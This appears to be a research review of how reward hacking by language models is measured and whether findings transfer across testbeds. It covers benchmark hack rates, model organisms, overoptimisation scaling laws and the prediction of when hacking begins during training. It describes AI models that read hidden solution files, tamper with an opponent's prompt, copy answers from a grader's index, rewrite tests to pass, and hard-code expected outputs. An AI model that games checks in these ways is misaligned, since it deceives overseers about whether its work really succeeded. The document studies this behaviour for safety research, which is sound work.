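Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave language models 21 text games to play and a mock file system containing planted hacks. A program records a hack when the model opens, changes or exploits the planted material, so nobody has to interpret transcripts. In the 13 single-player games, such as Wordle and Sudoku, one file contains the solution. Five of these games also have a bug in source code the model can read, such as one in Tower of Hanoi that lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, such as Battleship, the model can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent receives each turn.

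Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, with five runs of three games in each environment. A run counts as hacked if the model hacked in any of its three games. The table gives the percentage of hacked runs for five of the models.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug | Reading opponent's prompt | Editing opponent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
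| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 |

Roth and colleagues conclude that how much a model hacks in one setting doesn't predict how much it hacks in another. Their full results mostly support this. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five of the six pairs of hack types have rank correlations between about −0.5 and 0.2, including hidden solutions and bugs at about 0.1. The exception is reading and editing the opponent's prompt, at about 0.8. The files for these two hacks are in the same folder in the same games, and every model that edited a prompt also read one at some point.

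The weak correlations may be partly due to measurement problems. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity, or trigger a bug by accident because it plays badly. For example, a model that forgets the disk rule in Tower of Hanoi would count as hacking. This could help explain why bugs had the highest average rate, and why Gemma 4 exploited them in 36 per cent of runs but never hacked in any other way. The samples are also small. With five runs in each of five games, the difference between 28 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 40 per cent for its smaller sibling is three runs.

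### Thirteen models and four kinds of work

Rankings were far more stable in a benchmark of office-like computer tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models a command line, Python and multi-step jobs from four families: building a data pipeline, searching logs for the cause of a fault, speeding up a program, and reconstructing damaged records. Every job has an honest solution. The software logs each command and flags exploits such as editing the script that measures performance or inventing the output of a skipped step. In one job, which required finding certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, o3 came across an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it.

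Thaman mainly compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, and made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows how often each model used an exploit, in per cent.

| Task family | V3 | R1-Zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
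| Log search | 0.8 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Program speed | 0.7 | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Record reconstruction | 0.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| Overall | 0.6 | 13.9 | 13.3 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the overall rates, 0.1 to 2.6 and 10.0 to 18.5, do not overlap. Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Models from other companies show the same pattern. GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9 per cent of cases and the reasoning model o3 in 11.8 per cent, while the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were 0.8 and 4.6 per cent. The evidence from Anthropic's models is weaker because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9 per cent, is older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at zero, and the company may have become better at training this behaviour out.

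Apart from ties, the 13 models come in the same order in all four families, but the way Thaman calculated the exploit rates may have made the families look more alike than they were. Each family had only 10 tasks of six steps, so a single exploit should amount to more than 1 per cent of the observations, and rates such as 0.4 per cent can't be simple shares of them.

If the agreement is real, it is compatible with Roth and colleagues' results. Thaman's families differ in the work the model has to do but share a sandbox, a style of grading and similar opportunities to cheat, whereas Roth and colleagues' hack types are different opportunities to cheat. A model's tendency to hack may be fairly stable across tasks that offer similar exploits and still vary widely between exploits. The two benchmarks have only one model in common, o3, which had the second-highest rate of Thaman's 13 models but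 came seventh of 12 in the games.

### Harder tasks

Both benchmarks also varied the difficulty of the honest solution. Roth and colleagues made three games harder over five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks in Tower of Hanoi. The hack rate rose with each level for most of the five models and in most of the games. Thaman made harder versions of the office tasks with more data, stricter limits and additional hidden checks, but left the exploits unchanged. The rate rose for all 13 models, from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero.

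These results support the factor claim that models hack more when the honest work is harder. Hacking increased with difficulty in both testbeds, even though they used different tasks, different exploits and almost entirely different models. The amount of hacking differed between them, and Thaman warns evaluators not to assume that a low rate on an easy benchmark will hold in a harder deployment. A developer who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only on the standard tasks would have reported no hacking.

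### Taking a hack to a new task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether hacking itself spreads. Its testbed is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, so researchers can tell exactly which solutions are hacks.

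Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2 per cent of which happened to cheat, and then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Qwen2.5-7B had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but with the fine-tuning added, it hacked in 96 per cent of final tests, almost always by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from two other benchmarks, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. The models could see at most three of the tests for each problem. Another language model checked whether solutions that passed these visible tests had cheated, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. On HumanEval, the share of cheating solutions rose from 4 per cent before any of this training to 41 per cent afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from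 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 17 per cent. On LeetCode, the three models ended at 10, 14 and 10 per cent. One HumanEval task was to find a given number's largest divisor other than itself. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, and the model's program returned 1 for every input.

The models hacked the puzzle by rewriting the test, but hacked the new problems by hard-coding answers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit proxy rewards, not just one trick. This is plausible, but the new problems came in the same two-file format as the puzzle, with a similar prompt stating that only passing the test would earn a reward. The models could instead have learned to cheat whenever they receive a prompt of this kind.

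The measure could also exaggerate the spread, because it leaves out solutions that fail the visible tests. Suppose a model solves 60 problems honestly and cheats on 3, a rate of 3/63, or about 5 per cent. If training then damages its programming so that it solves only 10 honestly, the rate rises to 3/13, or 23 per cent, although the model cheats no more often. Khalifa and colleagues have a good reason to exclude failures, since a model that fails every test would otherwise look honest. To distinguish more cheating from worse programming, one would need the number of cheating solutions per problem as well as per pass.

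The lower rates on LeetCode don't fit the simple rule that harder tasks lead to more hacking. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the harder problems were also harder to hack. Thaman, by contrast, made honest work harder but kept the exploits the same. The rule is therefore more likely to carry over if it refers to how hard honest work is relative to the exploit. Anyone applying it to a new system would have to estimate both difficulties.

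Khalifa and colleagues also treat the spread to HumanEval as a reason to trust their testbed. The spread shows that training on the puzzle changes how a model behaves elsewhere, but not that a model trained on other tasks would begin to hack under the same conditions. Even within the testbed, some of those conditions led to hacking in some models but not others. Reinforcement learning alone led to hacking in only two of eight models, and Llama 3.1-8B didn't learn to hack even after fine-tuning on the same partly contaminated solutions.

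### From real regulations to invented ones

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to find profitable strategies under simulated regulations. The model writes a plan, such as how to buy the cheapest airline ticket under the carrier's terms, and a second language model simulates the result and scores it. Of the 72 environments, 32 use real rules as they stood before amendments closed their loopholes. Another 20 use invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 set those same invented rules in fictional worlds. The main measure is recall, the share of known loopholes that the model's plans exploit. Reinforcement learning reached 61 per cent recall on the real rules.

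Training on the historical cases also helped with the invented ones. Models trained directly on the invented rules in realistic language or on the fictional rules reached a recall of about 52 per cent on each set. The best of several saved versions of the model trained only on historical rules scored more than 15 points higher on both, though a typical version would have a smaller advantage. Direct training was also a weak baseline on the fictional rules, where sampling many plans from the untrained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes. Sampling found only 44 per cent on the invented rules in realistic language, so the evidence of transfer is stronger there.

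This experiment went from real cases to artificial ones, but a testbed user needs to go from artificial cases to real ones. That direction could be harder. Liu and colleagues found that recall soon stopped rising in the artificial cases, because each centres on one planted loophole. Real regulations have several interacting weaknesses, and the model kept finding new ones after the simulation had closed the earlier ones. Someone who had studied only planted loopholes might therefore expect a model to run out of exploits sooner than it would with real regulations.

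### Building the same behaviour in different ways

All these experiments vary the task, but researchers can also hold the behaviour constant and vary how they produce it. In AI safety, this approach goes back to *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023), which proposed training models to show dangerous failures so that researchers could study them under controlled conditions. In one suggested set-up, a model learns that its human evaluator prefers short answers and knows no Spanish. Researchers then ask it for a Spanish translation and check whether it gives a shorter but wrong one.

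Hubinger and colleagues' proposal describes a range of realism. At one end, researchers push a model so hard towards a failure that they prove only that the failure is possible. At the other, the failure arises in realistic training even though the developers try to avoid it, which is evidence of how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to use the amount of artificial steering needed to produce a failure to estimate how far off it is. They also wanted to test safety techniques on model organisms, because researchers already know that the failure is present. This works only if the test's result doesn't depend much on how researchers produced the failure.

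Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that whether findings carry over depends a great deal on how the testbed was trained. They used seven training recipes to give models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when military matters came up. Some recipes trained the model on conversations that show the quirk, some on documents that describe it, and others on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the most realistic recipe, the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original DPO data instead of adding a separate training stage afterwards. They adjusted the recipes so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

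They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. It identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on directly trained models. The researchers also created 96 students, which picked up a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. The oracle identified the quirk in only 16.3 per cent of attempts on students of trained models, and in 5.6 per cent when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO.

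The order of the recipes, from easiest to hardest to read, varied by quirk and sometimes between the two base models. This variation is probably not due to chance, since shuffling the training data made little difference, although Szablewski and colleagues checked this for only one quirk. Minder and colleagues had reported that mixing unrelated data into the training reliably hid a quirk, but in Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and no different in four. However, the most realistic recipe nearly always produced one of the two models that were hardest to read with the oracle or with steering, which amplifies the differences between a model and its original version.

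If these results extend to reward hacking, a tool that finds a planted hack in one model organism could easily miss the same hack in a model that learned it in a different way. They may not extend, because the models studied were small and learned their quirks from examples, whereas the model in CHERRL had to discover the rewarded feature for itself.

### What equal rates of a behaviour can hide

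In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for differences that might explain such results. They argue that a model organism should resemble its base model in general knowledge, quality of conversation, and the naturalness of its reasoning and internal activity. Matching the rate of the target behaviour does not guarantee any of these similarities. Two of Szablewski and colleagues' cake-baking organisms showed the quirk about 71 per cent of the time, but one kept repeating itself in ordinary conversation. In another collection, Pando, 80 organisms retained on average 86 per cent of the base model's score for conversation but only 47 per cent of its score for natural reasoning.

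These differences were correlated with what auditing tools could find. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with how well the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed the quirk. Comparisons of tools on damaged organisms may therefore partly reflect the damage.

However, the relationship changed direction in a third collection. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained models to show a gender, age or race bias in medical decisions and audited 163 of them. Among models with the gender bias, those that conversed better revealed less of the bias to a similar tool (a correlation of −0.40). Among models with the race bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more (0.49). Conversational skill and medical knowledge are different measures of ability. All the evidence is also correlational, so it doesn't show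 that restoring an organism's abilities would make its bias easier or harder to find.

The two studies also seem to disagree about whether realism makes a behaviour harder to find, perhaps because they mean different things by realism. Szablewski and colleagues mean realism in how the model acquired the behaviour, and their most realistic recipe usually hid the quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace mean realism in how the model performs afterwards, and in their study the logit lens worked better on the organisms that had kept more of their base model's abilities. A frontier model that learned to hack during ordinary training would be realistic in both senses, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

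### Which kinds of finding travelled

Claims about direction held up best, especially the claims that harder honest work and a heavier reliance on reinforcement learning go with more hacking. Claims about rates didn't hold up, and neither did most rankings of hack-prone models or of training recipes. To see why, we can split the hack rate of model $m$ in setting $s$ into three parts:

$$h_{ms} = a_m + b_s + c_{ms}.$$

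Here $a_m$ is the model's general tendency to hack, $b_s$ is the setting's effect on hacking, and $c_{ms}$ is the effect specific to that model in that setting. The difference between two models in the same setting doesn't depend on $b_s$, so if $c_{ms}$ is small, the difference is about the same in every setting, even if the rates themselves vary widely.

R1-Zero's rate exceeds V3's by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points in every one of Thaman's families, so the peculiar part is small compared with the difference between the models. In Roth and colleagues' games, o3 is 19 points above GLM-5.1 on hidden solutions but 60 points below it on reading the opponent's prompt. There the peculiar part is larger than any general tendency, and an average over the four hack types would predict a fifth poorly. The same reasoning applies to recipes for model organisms, with the quirk as the setting. Deployment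 is another setting, and nobody has measured the peculiar part, $c_{ms}$, there. A difference that barely changes across varied testbeds gives some reason to expect the same direction in deployment, but much less reason if the testbeds all offer similar exploits.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, provide further evidence that qualitative lessons can carry over. They took three lessons about fine-tuning from one area of research and tested each in another. All three held, at least in direction. For example, fine-tuning on another model's writing damaged a model's abilities both in simple experiments and in training meant to make a model safer. These results don't give a general success rate, because they chose lessons they had reason to think would carry over.

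Another of their lessons shows that a finding can carry over even if the explanation for it is incomplete. Previous work on safety training had suggested that a behaviour generalises better if the training data also states the reason for it. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box. With examples alone, it boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to other kinds of question. When each example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5 per cent. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxing still raised it to 62.5 per cent, and they have no explanation for this. The stated reason may account for only part of the improvement, which makes it harder to predict where the lesson will fail in other models or tasks.

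## Do onset points transfer?

A developer who learns from two testbeds that harder tasks lead to more hacking still doesn't know when hacking will begin in a new model. That requires an onset point, and researchers use "onset" for three different quantities. The first is a model size, as when Pan and colleagues' larger traffic networks learned policies that the smaller ones never did. The second is a step within a single training run. Wang and colleagues saw hacks take hold in CHERRL between steps 68 and 478. The third is a distance from the starting policy, usually a KL divergence, beyond which further training on the proxy lowers the true reward.

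An onset point in one of these units doesn't determine the onset point in another. If only models above 14 billion parameters hack, they might start at training step 50 or at step 5,000. Each step also changes the policy more at a higher learning rate, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine how far the policy has moved.

Studies that measure onset in the same unit may still define it as different events. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* counts hacking as established once it makes up at least 25 per cent of attempts at two evaluations in a row, which happened at about step 164 in its main run. A threshold of 50 per cent would have put onset at a later step, and hacking would never have reached a threshold of 70 per cent because it levelled off at about 65 per cent.

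### Model ships and dimensionless ratios

Engineers who tow model ships through a tank have a similar problem, since a speed measured on the model doesn't apply directly to the full-size ship. They solve it with *dimensionless ratios*, combinations of quantities whose units cancel. For the waves a ship makes, the important ratio is the Froude number,

$$\text{Fr} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{gL}},$$

where $v$ is the ship's speed, $L$ its length and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a 100-metre ship will travel at 10 metres per second. A 4-metre model has the same Froude number at 2 metres per second, and at that speed its waves are a scaled-down copy of the ship's. If the engineers towed the model at 10 metres per second, they would learn about a ship travelling at 50.

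Two systems are physically similar, with respect to some behaviour, if they agree on every dimensionless ratio that governs it. The idea appears to go back to Newton, according to Sterrett (2015, *Physically Similar Systems*), and the physicist Edgar Buckingham gave it its modern name in 1914. People recognised the importance of similarity in reasoning before Plato (Sterrett 2009, *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis*). Dimensionless ratios make such reasoning more exact, because they specify which similarities have to hold. With them, even a toy-sized model can give insight into the dynamics of a jet aeroplane (*Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, Physics Today).

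Engineers can't always match every ratio. The friction of water on a hull depends on the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times length. To match it in the same water, the 4-metre model would have to travel at 250 metres per second. Engineers therefore match the Froude number and calculate the friction separately, which they can do because they know which ratio governs which part of the drag.

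Nobody has a similar list for reward hacking. The odds ratio in CHERRL is one candidate, but it put the onsets in order only within each set of tasks. Another candidate, KL divergence, has no physical unit (the nat only indicates that the logarithm is natural), but that doesn't make its values comparable between systems. KL divergence adds up over an answer, so a policy that shifts by 0.02 nats per word shifts by 2 nats over 100 words and 20 nats over 1,000.

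### A formula for the distance

The best-known attempt to predict an onset in units of distance is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this model choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies.

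Gao and colleagues measured distance as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the KL divergence of the trained policy $\pi$ from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The divergence is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. At 7.4 nats, a typical answer is about 1,600 times as probable as it was before training. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

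$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how strongly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. To find the peak, we set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The KL divergence at the peak is the square of $d^*$. With larger reward models, $\beta$ was smaller and $\alpha$ hardly changed, so the true reward reached a higher peak, at a larger KL divergence.

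Some of these results are encouraging for extrapolation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy had a smaller KL divergence after the same number of steps, so the onsets would have agreed less well if Gao and colleagues had measured them in steps. But they tried only two policy sizes.

The distance at which the true reward starts to fall depends on the optimisation method. In *best-of-n* sampling, a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. This method improved and then damaged the true reward at much smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did, and it followed a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement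 learning has not passed such a strict test, because they chose it after seeing the full runs.

Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL divergence penalty during training, the kind that the engineers considering Laidlaw and colleagues' alternative presumably use now. Once the policy had moved a given distance, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Where it holds, the penalty helps only if developers choose its strength well, which requires a rough idea of where the true reward peaks.

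### Small errors and large shifts

The exponential in the formula makes the peak hard to locate. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ nats. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at $e^3 \approx 20.1$ nats. Near $\beta = 0.5$, a 1 per cent error in $\beta$ moves the peak by about 4 per cent, and this effect grows as $\beta$ gets smaller. The table shows what would happen if a developer believed $\beta$ was 0.5 and stopped at 7.4 nats.

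| Actual $\beta$ (with $\alpha = 1$) | Peak, in nats | Share of the possible gain at 7.4 nats | True reward back at its starting level, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 100% | 55 |
| 0.45 | 11.5 | 98% | 85 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 91% | 148 |
| 0.35 | 41.0 | 79% | 303 |

The curve is fairly flat around its peak, so a large error in the onset point may sacrifice little of the gain. Overshooting is somewhat worse than stopping early, but a developer who trains to 20.1 nats when the peak is at 7.4 still keeps 82 per cent of the gain. This tolerance depends on a smooth decline, so it would not hold for a hack that takes over abruptly.

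The last column shows how much the definition of hacking matters. In the first row, further training becomes harmful at 7.4 nats, but hacking begins only at 55 nats under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the starting policy as the base policy.

The formula also implies a kind of similarity. If we write $u = d/d^*$ for the distance as a fraction of the distance at the peak, and $R^*$ for the true reward there, then

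$$\frac{R}{R^*} = u\,(1 - \log u).$$

Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ appears, so all runs that obey the formula follow the same curve when each is measured against its own peak. In each of these runs, the true reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ corresponds to the Froude number because it determines where the peak lies. Engineers can calculate a ship's Froude number before building it, but $\alpha/\beta$ comes from a curve of the true reward, which the developers of a frontier model can't measure.

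### Later tests

Later research supports the rise and fall better than it supports the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which need no separate reward model. Their measure of true reward was the share of a policy's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the originals. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

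The choice between the two formulas matters to anyone who extrapolates from the early part of a run. Suppose we set the coefficients so that both give the same true reward at 1 nat and at 4 nats. If Gao and colleagues' formula then peaks at 7.4 nats, the quadratic peaks at 3.8.

Later studies disagree about the effect of policy size. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters began to over-optimise almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. This may not contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that larger reward models were more robust, because in the methods Rafailov and colleagues tested, the policy also serves as its own reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same judge to train policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of newly credited criteria that a panel of stronger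 judges rejected grew at a similar rate in all three.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output and found no orderly trend across model sizes. Models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters could train stably at a low learning rate, but one with 2.8 billion over-optimised at that rate and even at half of it. They trained each model only once per setting, so this could be chance. In runs that kept the KL penalty, the largest model trained stably while moving only a short distance from its starting point, and they conclude that a suitable limit on this distance, in nats, varies with model size.

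The accuracy of the proxy doesn't seem to be the missing ratio either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge stories and then trained policies against those judges, using a larger model's preferences as the true reward. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately, yet in seven of eight comparisons the policies trained against them peaked at a lower rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Either way, a judge's accuracy on existing stories was a poor guide to how well it withstood optimisation.

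The most promising ratio so far comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove, in a simplified model, that the true reward can rise by at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, $p$ the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the spread of the true reward. Beyond $K \approx \log(pM)$, moving further can't raise this limit. The natural quantity to compare across systems would then be $K/\log(pM)$. If $p$ is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles the useful distance, from 6.4 to 12.6 nats.

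Aouad and colleagues tested their theory using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The peak's height grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. This supports the ratio only indirectly, because an onset point concerns the peak's location rather than its height. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, which they name as a next step.

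### Starting rate and growth rate

When the hack is a distinct behaviour, such as tampering with tests, researchers usually measure onset in training steps. Within one fixed set-up, a model that already hacks fairly often can reach a given rate of hacking sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word.

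| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half of stories | Average growth in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 25% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 26% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 13% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 14% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 7% |

The last column follows from the other two (for "Tuesday", from the 47.7 per cent of stories it had reached by step 100). If the odds of a hack grow at a constant rate $g$ per step (in logarithms) from an initial share $p_0$, it reaches half of all answers after

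$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{g}\,\log\frac{1 - p_0}{p_0}$$

steps. The growth rate was almost the same for the two commonest words and lower for the rarer ones, probably because many batches contained no example to reinforce.

The formula also shows why the initial rate is a poor guide once the set-up changes. The initial rate enters only through a logarithm, while halving the growth rate doubles the time. At 25 per cent growth per step, a model that starts at 1 per cent reaches half in about 21 steps, while one that starts at 5 per cent but grows at 10 per cent needs about 31.

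Task difficulty and reasoning before answering both seem to affect the growth rate. Another Prime Intellect experiment rewarded the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the visible task. Hacking reached half of answers after 38 steps when the task was almost impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could steadily improve at it. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compared models that reason before answering with models that don't, using a planted reward for the word "absolutely". The reasoning models exploited the reward sooner, but both kinds eventually exploited it nearly all the time.

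### SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an onset point transfers from a smaller model to a larger one. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a loophole. The prompt stated that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own version that accepted any solution. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

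In Deng and colleagues' study, a *recipe* consists of the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate. The same starting model reached onset at very different times under different recipes, and onset times also varied between repeated runs of one recipe. A model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The researchers therefore set out to predict a range of onset times for each recipe without training the model under that recipe.

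Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network's weights and keeps track only of behaviour. For every problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It then repeats three operations:

1. It picks the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step.
2. It draws random attempts at each of them from the stored probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for all problems, according to which attempts earned more than the average for their problem.

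Leaving out a term that smooths the changes, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t).$$

For each problem, $\Delta_t$ is the change so far in the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack, relative to other outcomes, and $\rho_t$ follows the learning rate. Depending on the attempts drawn at that step, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens existing changes and $b_t$ adds new ones. Through both terms, a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues learned these effects from records of real training runs.

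The random draws matter most when a hack is rare. If 1 per cent of attempts at a problem are hacks, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 64 has a 47 per cent chance. More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier in the real runs too.

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each and compared the median onsets with those of real runs. As a baseline, they predicted the median onset of five real runs from five other real runs of the same recipe.

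| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
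| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. A simulation can do better than real runs here because onsets vary so much between runs that the median of five is a noisy estimate, while SimHack could average over 100 simulated runs.

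The average makes both methods look slightly better than they are. The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that none of those runs reached onset, in which case Deng and colleagues recorded the last step instead. Excluding that recipe, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. SimHack was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting early onset, the step before which only a fifth of runs had begun to hack. The losses were 7.9 and 8.3 per cent on their measure, which penalises late predictions more than early ones. Someone deciding when to stop a single expensive run would care more about this early step than about the median.

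SimHack based its prediction on the larger model's behaviour before training as well as on the small model. Deng and colleagues estimated that behaviour from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems. That is about a million attempts, some 17 times as many as an average training run in their study produced, but they needed to collect them only once for all eight recipes, and sampling takes less compute than training. In terms of physical similarity, they measured the starting state on the target and assumed that rewarded behaviour would spread in the same way in both models.

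The test of that assumption was fairly easy. Both models belong to the same family, differ less than sevenfold in size, and were trained with their reasoning mode off, on the same problems with the same loophole. Deng and colleagues also studied a second loophole, hard-coding the answers to visible examples, but they refitted SimHack to runs with that loophole. SimHack learns separate effects for each problem, so it has no values for problems missing from the runs used to fit it.

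The model family may matter too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. SimHack has to learn how one hack makes others more likely, so if its effects are fitted to a small Qwen model, it could predict too late an onset for a GPT-OSS model.

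### Order, relative timing and absolute values

The evidence for transfer is strongest for the order of onsets. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four new orderings of the training problems, then tried them on real models. Hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began. Across all eight orderings, predicted and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. A developer could use such a ranking even if every predicted onset were off by the same factor. But all these comparisons kept the problems and the loophole fixed. In CHERRL, where the tasks changed, the bias that took hold first on health questions never took hold on instructions.

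Relative timing is less dependable. In the main run of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the model became able to judge its own solutions at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at step 47, and to explain how to exploit them at step 103. Sustained hacking followed at step 164. The warning these abilities give can vary, even as a fraction of the time to onset. When the researchers took a model that already hacked and blocked all but one of its exploits, its understanding of the remaining exploit rose only 12 to 17 steps before its use.

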